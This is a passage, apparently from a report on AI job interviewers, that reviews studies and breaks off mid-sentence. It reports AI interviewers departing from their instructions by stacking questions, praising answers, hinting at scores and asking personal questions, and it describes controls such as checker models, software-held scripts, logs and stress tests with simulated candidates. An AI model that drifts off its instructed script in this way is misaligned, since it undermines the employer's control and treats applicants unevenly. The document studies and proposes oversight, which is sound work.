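Models also break rules when nobody pushes them to. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, built a voice interviewer called InterviewBot from an outline, a short set of instructions and a 2025 preview of OpenAI's GPT-4o voice model. They kept the set-up simple to see what the model did by default. It interviewed 15 students at an American university about their use of AI tools. These were research interviews, and the researchers told participants there were no right or wrong answers.

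Two researchers classified all 428 of InterviewBot's turns. Although the instructions said to ask one question at a time, 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question (28.7%) contained two or more. Participants often answered the first question and skipped the rest, which leaves a gap in the data from a research interview. In a hiring interview, the applicant could lose points, because a scoring program may treat the unanswered part as if the applicant couldn't answer it.

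InterviewBot seldom followed up on what participants said. It asked for an example or more detail in only 21 turns, 4.9% of the total. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers counted any turn with several questions as stacked, even if one of those questions was a follow-up. By contrast, 27.1% of turns were bare acknowledgements. One participant complained that it kept saying "wow, that's interesting".

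InterviewBot praised participants' effort, for instance by calling their examples great, and also endorsed opinions they hadn't settled on yet. Zhang and colleagues consider encouragement useful as long as it doesn't supply the participant's view. A hiring interviewer needs a stricter rule, because telling a candidate they gave "great examples" already hints at a score.

The researchers call their percentages a snapshot of one model version. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate how often they initially agreed, so the count of probing turns, which depends on interpretation, is approximate and less reliable than the count of stacked questions.

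Asking few follow-up questions would not necessarily be a fault in a job interview. Researchers want unexpected answers and instruct their interviewers to pursue them. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) instructs the model to treat its questionnaire as a guide, not a rigid script, and to put topics participants raise ahead of the planned questions. An employer comparing applicants would usually prefer that the model put the planned questions first and ask only a few follow-ups, on the same terms for every applicant.

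### Other interviewers and newer models

Some AI interviewers probe too little, but an AI can also ask many more questions than a person would. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to a text-chat interview with either a person or a small model of seven billion parameters. Although both kinds of interviewer had the same guide and instructions, in the 41 interviews that the researchers analysed, the AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the people did, in about the same time.

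On the first day, the AI interviewer repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the topic. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the system. An employer whose interviewer fails like this can't just discard the results, because real applicants have already had the interview. The human interviewers also fell short of the full guide. They rarely reached its third part in their half-hour slots, and the researchers dropped that part.

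The most favourable evidence comes from surveys. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) looked at three studies of AI voice interviewers, one of which used a 123-question survey, and found no reports of invented questions or questions out of order. That is weaker evidence than a count of zero, but it is believable because most survey questions have fixed wording and many have fixed answer choices. Problems seem more likely when the model has to improvise. The same review cites research on product feedback in which GPT-4's improvised follow-ups drew out less depth than a list written beforehand.

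*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 mini, the newest model to conduct interviews in any of these studies, to run five research interviewers with 450 people. In the transcripts that participants rated worst, the most common failure was repetition. Some interviewers, especially InterviewGPT, kept repeating a question after answers they treated as inadequate. One participant protested at being asked a question for the sixth time. Another interviewer, LLMRoleplay, asked about every topic in its guide, requested detail where it was missing, and moved on when a topic was finished. Both interviewers ran on the same model, so the difference came from the instructions and software around it, which an employer or vendor can change.

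None of these studies used a flagship 2026 model as the interviewer. Stronger models may well ask several questions at once less often and lose their place in the script less often, since the rules for avoiding these errors are fairly simple. It is harder to guess whether they would coach candidates less, because a more capable model can also give better hints.

Ivey and colleagues also tested the five interviewers on simulated participants, and the results predicted those with real people well (an average correlation of .86 across 12 measures). This is encouraging for simulated testing, but it doesn't validate RoleFUZZER's simulated candidates, which were designed differently and behaved in more difficult ways.

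The simulation was less accurate about discomfort. Simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. Real participants more often said nothing to the interviewer and either reported the question with an on-screen button, which signaled the interviewer to change the subject, or left a note in the survey afterwards. Job applicants have even less reason to object, so an employer that waits for complaints will probably miss most of the questions its AI should not have asked.

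## Ways to keep an AI interviewer on its script

An employer can take steps before, during and after an interview to limit what the AI interviewer says. The employer needs controls at more than one stage, because a control that prevents the AI from skipping questions may not stop it from giving hints or asking personal questions.

Suppose Ana finishes her story about the missing claim and adds, "I left that job when my son was born." A model guided only by a prompt might congratulate her, or ask how old the boy is or who looks after him now. The insurer wants the model to go on to the next question, as it would if she had left because the office closed.

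### Before the interview

An approved question bank lists the questions the AI may ask, each with a number, fixed wording and a link to the part of the job analysis that justifies it. Somebody has to write and review the bank for each job, which might take a few days. If the bank has no questions about children, an interviewer that can only read from it can't ask a candidate about childcare. But if the employer just pastes the bank into a prompt, the model can still add questions.

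Some systems have no question bank. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes a hiring interviewer in which GPT-5 writes each question to gather evidence for a rubric, while a separate GPT-5 judge updates its estimate of the applicant. In simulated interviews, applicants' answers changed the judge's estimates more when the interviewer could see the rubric.

There is an argument for showing the interviewing model the rubric, but the model can then disclose it to candidates. A bank of prewritten questions avoids this problem because the question writers have already used the rubric, so the employer can leave it out of the model's instructions. The model might still infer what a good answer looks like, but it can't reveal the scoring scale.

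Written rules for follow-up questions set when the AI may ask one, how many it may ask and what each is for. One rule might be: "If the applicant hasn't said what they did themselves, ask once." Specific rules seem to work better than a general request for good questions. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) compares follow-up questions by GPT-4o and by people in interviews about what users want from software. With little guidance, raters scored the model's questions no worse than the human ones for relevance, clarity and informativeness. When the model and the human writers both had to avoid a specified common interviewer mistake, raters preferred the model's questions. The raters judged single questions, so the study doesn't show whether a model would apply such rules evenly to hundreds of applicants.

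The employer can test all this on simulated candidates before it interviews real applicants, but how much the test catches depends on how varied those candidates are. Ghate and colleagues crossed 16 kinds of candidate behaviour with the four principles in their interviewer's instructions, which gave a grid of 64 combinations. When they simply asked a model to invent difficult candidates, the conversations covered 69% of the combinations for the interviewer role. When they used the grid to direct the search, the same number of conversations covered at least 89%. Across the five roles they tested, they also found 26% more types of failure with the grid. An employer should therefore list the behaviours before creating the simulated candidates, including a candidate who begs for a hint, one who won't stop talking and one who mentions a new baby.

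Simulation takes fairly little compute. Ivey and colleagues found that a model with only four billion parameters could simulate participants and predict results with real people almost as well as a much larger one (an average correlation of .83 instead of .86). However, they left out hostile participants and people with mental or physical impairments, which are hard to simulate. A good result from a test like theirs would be little evidence of how the interviewer treats an applicant with a stammer.

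A test result applies only to the version of the model, prompt and software that the employer tested. Guven and colleagues point out that companies that host models can update them without notice or withdraw them. In the study *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, DeepSeek-R1 interviewed the first 20 participants but was no longer available when the second group of 26 began, so DeepSeek-V4 interviewed that group. If this happened during a hiring campaign, different models would interview the early and late applicants.

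An employer can ask its vendor for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, or run an open model on its own servers, as Guven and colleagues did. Either way, it should repeat the tests after every change to the model or prompt, even a one-line edit. Using the same simulated candidates each time makes the results easier to compare. Repeating the tests monthly would also help catch unannounced changes.

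### During the interview

The surest way to keep questions in order is to have ordinary software hold the list, record which questions have been asked and supply the next one, leaving the model at most to word it. Guven and colleagues built their interviewer roughly this way. They fixed the main questions in advance and gave a model three separate tasks: judging whether an earlier answer had already covered a question, rewording questions to fit the conversation, and writing follow-ups. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a similar platform on which researchers can switch off the rewording, so that interviewees get the main questions verbatim.

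A hiring interview is probably better without the first two tasks. If a model skips question five because Ana's earlier answers seem to cover it, she loses a chance to score that the next applicant gets. Asking it anyway may make her repeat herself.

Software can also enforce limits that the model can't override. *Structure Matters* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot with 12 stages, one of which can't end until the user has sent at least two messages. Interviewing software could likewise prevent the model from ending an interview until it had asked every required question. InterviewBot, which Zhang and colleagues controlled only through its prompt and outline, sometimes ended interviews too early. Ivey and colleagues had the opposite problem in pilot tests, where interviewers ran out of questions but had no way to end the interview, leaving participants stuck.

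This control prevents skipped, repeated and reordered questions, but it doesn't restrict the model's output between them. The software will send question four after Ana's remark, but if the model is allowed to respond first, its response can still include a question about her son.

A second program can catch that by checking each utterance before the applicant hears it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that works this way. The driver hears a reply only after it passes, and a failed draft goes back for revision up to a set number of times.

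Plain code can handle the simplest checks, such as a reply's length or its number of question marks. In *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) instructed their model to acknowledge each answer in under ten words, without asking a question, and to rewrite any reply that broke a rule. Code that counts words would enforce the limit more reliably than a model checking its own replies.

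Checking a question's meaning requires a model, because a question like "Who's with him today?" contains no word that a filter could sensibly ban. The best evidence on such checks comes from customer service. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a checker that read the conversation and the company's rules before an AI agent could take actions such as changing a flight booking. GPT 5.4 completed 46% of airline tasks correctly in all four attempts without the checker, 50% when it reviewed its own proposed actions, and 58% with the separate checker. The checker was also GPT 5.4, so the improvement didn't come from using a stronger model.

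The checker needs access to the conversation. When Kang and colleagues tested a version without the dialogue, all 104 attempts at tasks that required a legitimate change failed. Interviews also require this context, because "How did you cope with that?" is a reasonable question after a story about an angry customer but a personal one after a remark about a birth.

Kang and colleagues checked only actions, so their system would have missed an improper promise. An AI interviewer acts almost entirely by speaking, so a checker would have to review every turn the model composes. Each check costs money and delays the AI's reply. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a smaller checker made each attempt about 13% cheaper but gave only half the improvement. Employers can avoid most of the cost and delay by approving the question bank in advance and checking only new wording.

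If a checker wrongly blocks 2% of harmless drafts and the model composes 20 turns in each interview, about a third of interviews will have at least one false alarm. These false alarms do little harm if the software then moves on to the next approved question.

The simplest way to control how an AI interviewer responds to volunteered personal information is to give it a set reply. The instructions that Ghate and colleagues wrote for their interviewer count even a brief acknowledgement of such information as a partial deviation, so "Congratulations!" would be one. This strictness is reasonable because an interviewer that responds warmly to news of a baby may respond quite differently to news of a divorce.

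The insurer could have the AI reply to every answer with "Thank you. Here's the next question." Reserving this line for personal remarks would require a classifier to detect them, and it would miss some. However, giving the same reply every time sounds cold. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants felt that the bot was listening when it paraphrased their answers, but not when it made generic remarks. An employer can probably accept some coldness in a short screening interview.

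If an applicant asks for help, for example by explaining that a hearing impairment makes the synthetic voice hard to follow, the AI should hand over to a person instead of thanking them with a set reply and continuing. It should also hand over if the applicant is distressed or asks to speak to somebody, if there is a technical fault, or if two drafts in a row are rejected.

There is little evidence on how well handovers work. Zhang and colleagues recommend them partly because they had no way to step in once an InterviewBot session had started, but they didn't test one. The staff time is easier to estimate. If 10,000 people apply and 2% need a handover, staff have to do 200 extra interviews. Many applicants will be online in the evening, so most of those 200 will have to book another time. The person who takes over needs the same protocol and a note of where the AI stopped, or the handover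 will itself cause departures from the script. Ana's remark shouldn't trigger a handover, because sending every parent to a human interviewer would be a new way of treating parents differently.

### After the interview

A log should link every utterance to a numbered item in the protocol and record the exact words, the versions of the model and prompt, and the checker's decision. In Ana's case, the log might show that the model drafted "How old is he?", the checker rejected it, and the software gave the set reply and went on to question four. The insurer would then know that the checker worked and that the model was still drafting off-script questions.

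Recording these links during the interview is much easier than reconstructing them later. Guven and colleagues' software labelled each part of the AI-led interviews automatically, but the researchers had to work out the labels for the human-led interviews afterwards and didn't trust those labels enough to use them in the analysis.

A log can also reveal problems in the design. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviewed 246 people and stored each question, its estimate of the participant's expertise and its decision to accept or rewrite the question. The system deliberately gave harder questions to people who seemed to know more. On a four-point scale of complexity, questions averaged 3.56 for experts and 1.42 for novices. Adjusting the difficulty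 makes sense in research, but it would in effect give job applicants different tests. The system's checker wouldn't have flagged this, because it looked only for repeated questions.

Logs show what the software sent to the synthetic voice, but the applicant may have heard something different if the connection failed, so the employer should keep the recording too. Logs also preserve personal details. Even if the AI ignored Ana's remark about her son, it is still in the transcript, where a scoring program or a recruiter can read it. The insurer could remove the remark from the copy used for scoring and restrict access to the original.

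Transcript review catches problems that the other controls miss, such as a hint that the checker misclassified as an ordinary follow-up. Reviewers need precise categories. They could start from the seven that Zhang and colleagues used for InterviewBot's turns and add coaching, disclosure of the rubric and personal questions.

Reading every transcript takes a lot of work, but a model can do a first pass. When Ivey and colleagues had a model rate features such as leading questions and coherence, its ratings matched human ratings about as well as the human ratings matched each other (.60 to .80 for the model and .62 to .70 among the raters, where 1 is perfect agreement). People could then read the transcripts that the model flags and a random sample of the rest. But any review comes after the interview, so the employer may have to offer some applicants a second one.

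### Measuring adherence

An employer can summarise adherence with three measures. Suppose the protocol for Ana's interview has eight required questions. A badly controlled interviewer asks 13 questions: seven of the required ones, five follow-ups from the approved list, and one of its own about her son.

| Measure | Calculation | Ana's interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Required questions asked ÷ required questions in the protocol | 7 ÷ 8 = 88% |
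| Off-bank rate | Questions that match nothing in the approved bank or follow-up list ÷ all questions asked | 1 ÷ 13 = 8% |
| Follow-up rate | Follow-ups asked ÷ required questions asked | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 |

Averages of these measures can make the interviews look better than they were. If an interviewer asks each of eight required questions 99% of the time, and its omissions are independent, about 8% of interviews will omit at least one question. The employer should also report the share of interviews with full coverage. A harmless "Could you say that again?" and a question about childcare count equally toward the off-bank rate, so the employer should count serious breaches separately. The follow-up rate should vary little between applicants, and a later test can compare it across groups.

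Serious breaches should be rare, so reviewers have to read many transcripts to show that the rate is low. If they draw 300 at random and find no breach, the employer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. This is because, if the true share of interviews with a breach were p, the chance of drawing 300 clean transcripts would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean transcripts. The limit is about 5% with 60 transcripts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000.

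If reviewers find no breaches in a sample of 300, the result supports an upper limit of 1% on the breach rate. Finding one breach raises the limit to about 1.6%. If reviewers overlook one breach in five, a sample in which they find none supports a limit of about 1.2%.

The calculation assumes a random sample from a single version of the system, so transcripts from before a model change don't show how the new version behaves. An overall limit can also hide a problem in a small group. If only 30 of the 300 transcripts come from applicants with a particular accent, a clean result shows only that the rate for those applicants is below about 10%.

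### How much freedom to allow

How much checking an employer needs depends on how much freedom it gives the model. There are three main options:

| | Verbatim questions only | Follow-ups from a fixed list | Composed follow-ups within limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model decides | Nothing about the questions | Whether to ask a follow-up, and which one | Whether to ask a follow-up, and how to word it |
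| Main remaining risk | An applicant who misunderstands gets no second chance | Some applicants get more follow-ups than others | Uneven follow-ups, hints and personal questions |
| Main checking cost | Approving the questions once | Counting follow-ups in the log | Checking each composed turn live and reviewing transcripts |

Under either of the first two options, the AI can't ask about Ana's son as long as it speaks only approved lines. When it composes its own follow-ups, it could ask about him if the model writes such a question and the checker misses it.

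Follow-up questions that the AI composes would be worth the extra risk if they produced better evidence about applicants. They do seem to produce more material. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 139 homeowners to an interview with an adaptive AI and 154 to fixed questions on the same topics. The adaptive interviews drew longer answers that covered more themes in more depth.

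The researchers then gave each transcript to a model to predict how that person would respond to advertisements and marketing claims. Both kinds of interview led to better predictions than demographic details alone, but the adaptive interviews did no better than the fixed ones. The extra detail from the adaptive interviews was still useful for discovering what customers wanted.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* reports a similar result. Twenty-six people answered both adaptive and fixed follow-ups, and a model used their answers to predict their choices in 25 moral and social dilemmas. Its accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. This is weak evidence against adaptive questions, because the model's predictions from any part of the interview did not reliably beat guessing the most common answer,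 so better follow-ups may have had little chance to help. Adaptive follow-ups did help the model identify participants' personality types.

Neither study measured job performance. A follow-up about how Ana found the missing claim relates much more closely to the work she would do than a conversation about windows does to someone's reaction to an advertisement. So follow-ups that the AI composes could be more valuable in hiring than these results suggest, particularly for specialist jobs where nobody can foresee every useful question.

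For high-volume jobs, follow-up questions from a fixed list look like the best default. They give applicants a second chance to explain themselves, and the employer can approve every word in advance. The strictest version is to ask every applicant the same follow-ups, which treats them evenly but makes the interview longer.

An employer that prefers to let the AI compose follow-up questions could test whether they help. It would score each transcript twice, once with those questions and their answers and once without, and later check which scores better predicted the performance of the people it hired. Because both scores come from the same people, this would take fewer hires than comparing two separate groups.

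## Field experiments with AI-led interviews

Most tests of AI interviewers have used simulated candidates, students or survey participants, but three field experiments have studied people applying for real jobs. The largest compared an AI with human interviewers, another compared AI interviews with résumé screening, and the third compared recorded interviews with live ones.

### 70,000 applications in the Philippines

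PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment based on 70,884 applications that the company received between March and June 2025. An earlier version, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives most of the detailed figures.

A computer randomly assigned each of the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Zhao and Wei note that the main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

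Recruiters and the AI used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work, career goals and experience. Jabarian and Henkel's preregistered plan, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), describes the AI as following a script that copied the recruiters' questions and follow-up strategies. The AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

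| Share of all applications | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI group had 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in offers is about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2026 version adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

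AI interviews didn't improve one-month retention among people who started work, which was 82% in both groups. Recruiters did make more offers after AI interviews, and 73% of the people who accepted one started work, compared with 69% after human interviews. Chicago Booth reports a 6% gain in retention among people who started the job, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer.

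### Why recruiters made more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to the AI collecting more useful information. Recruiters may also have judged the two kinds of interview differently, since they knew which ones the AI had conducted and had conducted the human-led ones themselves. A recruiter who has just had an awkward phone call may be harsher than one listening to a recording of someone else's. On a three-point scale, AI-led interviews averaged 2.01 and human-led ones 1.90. The whole difference came from recruiters giving the AI-led interviews more 2s and fewer 1s.

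The extra hires were no more likely to drop out, though they should have been if recruiters had merely become more lenient. This favours the information explanation, but a month is a short test in an industry where up to 60% of American staff leave each year.

Still, recruiters seemed to trust the AI's interviews less than their own. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only about 4 points higher after an AI one. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test.

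The human review also took longer. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 in the human group. The median for the whole process was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. An employer that automates only the interview may therefore find that recruiters' reviews become the bottleneck, and be tempted to automate their decisions too. The experiment provides no evidence about the effects of doing so.

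### Controlled variance

Jabarian and Henkel use the term "controlled variance" for interviews that are more uniform than human ones but still respond to the applicant. By covering the same topics in a similar order, an AI could reduce the noise from recruiters each running interviews in their own way.

For the 2025 version, the researchers had a language model count the topics in each transcript. A topic counted only if the interviewer asked about it and the applicant gave a real answer. The 2026 version has further measures. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned commentary on a January 2026 draft, reports two of them, which appear in the last two rows here:

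| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of topics covered | 5.53 | 6.78 |
| Interviews that covered ten or more topics | 25% | 50% |
| Correlation for topic order | .33 | .53 |
| Similarity of questions to the guide | .43 | .59 |

This is the best available evidence on whether an AI departs from its protocol more than people do, and on these measures it departs less. But the AI covered more topics partly because it ended fewer interviews early. Recruiters stopped about 25% of their interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, compared with about 7% for the AI. A recruiter who ends a call for that reason covers fewer topics without straying from the guide. The share of interviews that were complete from opening to closing was much closer, at 39% for recruiters and 42% for the AI.

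The AI also lost some interviews for reasons that didn't affect human interviewers. Applicants refused to talk to an AI in 5% of its interviews, and the system failed in 7%.

The AI's interviews were also far from uniform. Their topic-order correlation was .53, which is low if 1 means that every interview followed the guide's order, as would happen if software controlled the question order.

Averages like these also can't rule out rare but serious breaches. Suppose the AI asks 20 questions per interview, and in one interview out of 100, one of them is about childcare. Even if that question had a similarity of 0 to the guide, the average would only fall from .5900 to .5897. Among 40,000 applicants, about 400 would have been asked an improper question. The guide's questions about shifts and commuting can lead applicants to mention family, so these transcripts would be a good place to look for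 such breaches. Breaches have been far more common with simulated candidates who push a model for hints, but nobody knows how often they occur with ordinary applicants.

### What applicants chose and reported

Of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78% chose the AI, including 82% of remote applicants and 69% of those who came in person. One likely reason is that the AI could interview people immediately. The procedure may also have nudged some remote applicants toward the AI, which phoned those who didn't respond to the invitation in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

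The 78% is consistent with the many withdrawals in Greenhouse's US survey because the survey covered all of a candidate's applications. The US candidates may also have had better alternatives than Filipino applicants for entry-level jobs did.

Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter (3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6 for language, and 47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills). An employer that offers a choice therefore can't judge the AI by comparing the two groups' pass rates, because a gap could come from differences between the applicants.

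Applicants who answered a survey after random assignment were less likely to report gender discrimination by an AI (3.30%, or 62 people) than by a recruiter (5.98%, or 22 people). At the AI group's rate, about 12 people in the human group would have reported discrimination, so the result depends on roughly ten answers. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and some applicants may not think of a machine as able to discriminate.

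The 12% increase in offers is an average over all applicants, so there could still be a large gap between the sexes. About 60% of applicants were women. Suppose recruiters offered jobs to 8.7% of both sexes after human interviews, but to 8.3% of women and 11.9% of men after AI interviews. Total offers would rise by the same 12%, but women's impact ratio would fall to 0.70, well below the four-fifths threshold. These rates by sex are invented, but the published increase is as consistent with them as with equal treatment.

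The partner firm supplied the data but, according to the authors, had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist in August 2025, after the study was complete. Because the study was registered in advance, the researchers had less room to pick favourable outcomes. A similar result from researchers with no link to the company would still be reassuring.

### AI interviews against résumé screening

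Aka, Palikot, Ansari and Yazdani (2025) studied whether an AI interview helps recruiters choose finalists for junior technical jobs. Their paper, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, first circulated as *Better Together*. They worked with micro1, which makes Zara. Ansari and Yazdani are affiliated with the company.

The micro1 interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes. The AI asks an opening question about each skill the job needs, composes follow-ups, and rates the applicant's skills from "not familiar" to "senior". Recruiters get a report with the ratings. They can open the full transcript but usually don't.

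In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four jobs completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned half to recruiters who saw the AI report, and half to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a computer-generated résumé score. The 140 shortlisted applicants were then invited to an interview with a hiring manager who didn't know which group they came from. With no-shows counted as failures, 46% of those chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. After weighting by job, the difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34. The report probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

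The second experiment put the AI interview into a live hiring process for a junior software engineer. Of 34,493 applicants, the researchers sent 25,536 to the AI interview and the rest straight to résumé screening. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the other group. This difference could easily be chance, since a gap that large came up about 15% of the time when the researchers shuffled the group labels at random. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics made the result stronger. Part of the gap may also exist because recruiters had more applicants to choose from in the AI group, which alone produced a difference of 4.5 points in one of the researchers' simulations.

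In both experiments, applicants in the comparison groups reached the final round on their résumés, so neither experiment compares an AI interviewer with a human one. An early interview by a recruiter might have helped as much, or more. Both experiments also measured success in another interview, not job performance.

Recruiters made the shortlists in the second experiment, but the software strongly influenced their choices. It gave a pass label to 287 applicants, about 1% of those invited, and in practice recruiters concentrated on them. Recruiters could choose someone else, but they would have had to search through about 25,000 other applicants. An employer that called this process human decision-making would be formally correct but misleading.

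Three-quarters of the invited applicants never completed the interview. Men were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to drop out than women, so women's completion rate was roughly 94% of men's. This gap is small, and the researchers inferred sex from first names. They also estimated that applicants spent about 53 hours on interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

The AI interview also changed which kinds of applicant did well. The third of applicants whose ranking improved most under the AI's scores averaged 24 years old with 2.7 years' experience, while the third whose ranking fell most averaged 27 with 5.6 years. This shift could help people with little experience, but an employer with older applicants should check whether it works against them.

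### Recorded interviews scored by AI and by recruiters

In the third experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly divided 3,296 applicants. They invited 2,535 to record answers to five fixed questions, and 94 to answer the same questions live on Zoom with a human interviewer. The other 667 only had to click a link to remain under consideration. No AI conducted an interview, but a commercial recruitment platform provided AI scores along with the interview software. All four authors work at universities, and the Australian Research Council funded the study.

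The share of applicants who continued was 85% when they only had to click, 68% for the live interview, and 40% for the recorded one. The live interview figure has a wide margin of error because the group was small. The researchers told applicants in advance whether recruiters or an AI would assess their recording. Those who expected an AI were only 3 percentage points less likely to complete it, a difference that could be chance. Completion was 6 points lower when applicants had to record video instead of audio. Most of the people who dropped out seem to have disliked recording themselves with nobody there, although applicants in surveys do object to AI scoring.

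To find out why, the researchers showed 606 other people an invitation to one of the two kinds of interview. Those invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited more people, which made their chances look worse, and rated the process less fair (6.6 versus 7.8 out of 10).

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, but there was no such gap among those who only had to click. The average completion rate was 40%, so women's rate was a little under nine-tenths of men's. The researchers found no similar pattern by race.

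The platform's AI and at least one professional recruiter then scored each of the 1,019 completed interviews. The AI read only the transcript, while recruiters watched or listened to the recording. The AI ranked women and applicants from under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, higher than the recruiters did. The differences are clearest among the top scorers:

| Share of the top-scoring quarter | Recruiters | AI |
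| --- | --- | --- |
| Men (59% of those assessed) | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Under-represented minorities (32% of those assessed) | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The AI's shortlists in Avery and colleagues' study were more diverse than the recruiters', but a more diverse shortlist can still show adverse impact, including against men, whom Title VII also protects. Given these shares, a man's chance of reaching the AI's top quarter was about 0.64 times a woman's, while a woman's chance of reaching the recruiters' top quarter was about 0.85 times a man's. A real employer would do this calculation separately for each job, and the gap in the AI's shortlists might be justified if the women had given better answers.

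Some evidence suggests that the AI's scores were informative. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. With both scores in the same analysis, applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 6.8 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 0.9 points for the recruiters' score. Recruiters also tended to let an early impression carry over. Their scores for later questions correlated above .80 with their score for the first, while the AI's correlations were between .49 and .56.

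However, the AI's score on its own explained only 2% of the variation in who had a new job (a correlation of about .14). Having a new job is also a poor measure of job performance. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used this platform, so a high score may partly predict who gets hired by other employers that use the same software.

### Can the results be combined?

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, AI asked questions more consistently than people did, and in Avery and colleagues' experiment, it scored answers better. Each result comes from a different arrangement, so together they don't establish that an employer should use AI for both tasks.

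| | Who asked | Who scored | Who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or recruiter | Recruiters | Recruiters |
| Aka and colleagues | AI | AI | Recruiters, then a hiring manager |
| Avery and colleagues | Fixed questions on screen, or a person on Zoom | AI and recruiters, separately | The researchers, to compare shortlists |

The scoring program in Avery and colleagues' experiment assessed answers to fixed questions. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Its results may not carry over to interviews in which a language model composes the follow-up questions. The program might also give candidates credit for answers that the interviewing model had hinted at. The recruiters in the Philippines who listened to recordings could at least have noticed such hints.

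Aka and colleagues' experiment comes closest to combining a structured AI interview with an adverse impact audit, but 70 finalists are too few to compare pass rates between groups. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment is large enough, and they had data on applicants' gender, which they used as a control variable. If 60% of their AI group were women and the offer rates for women and men were similar, the women's impact ratio would be accurate to within about 0.06. Comparing it with the ratio for the human-interviewed group would show whether the AI had widened or narrowed the gap between women and men.

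## How answers are transcribed and scored, and where groups fare differently

If one group of applicants scores lower than another, the group may have given weaker answers, or the software may have transcribed or scored good answers incorrectly. To find out which, an employer has to trace answers from the recording to the total score.

Suppose Ana says of her angry customer, "I didn't hang up when he shouted. I searched by address and found the claim under his wife's policy." The software records her voice, converts it to text, rates the text against a rubric and combines that rating with those for her other answers. At any of these steps, something unrelated to the job can lower her score.

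### From voice to text

Problems can start before the software recognises any words, because a live AI interviewer has to detect when an applicant has finished speaking. If it treats two seconds of silence as the end of an answer, it will cut off some people who stammer and some who are searching for a word in their second language.

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the substituted words (S), the missing words (D, for deletions) and the added words (I, for insertions). They divide the total by N, the number of words in the human transcript:

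word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If the software turns Ana's first sentence into "I did hang up when he shouted", one word in seven is wrong, a word error rate of 14%. That error makes her look like somebody who hangs up on customers. Writing "shouts" instead of "shouted" would do no harm, but the error rate would be the same. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) lists this equal weighting of errors among the measure's known weaknesses, along with its unreliable link to performance on later tasks. A gap in word error rate between groups therefore suggests that their scores may differ, but it doesn't show by how much.

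The best-known gap is between Black and white speakers. A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, summarised in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), found that five commercial transcription systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the cause is pronunciation rather than word choice.

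Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, report tests from 2022 on people from Washington State, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people:

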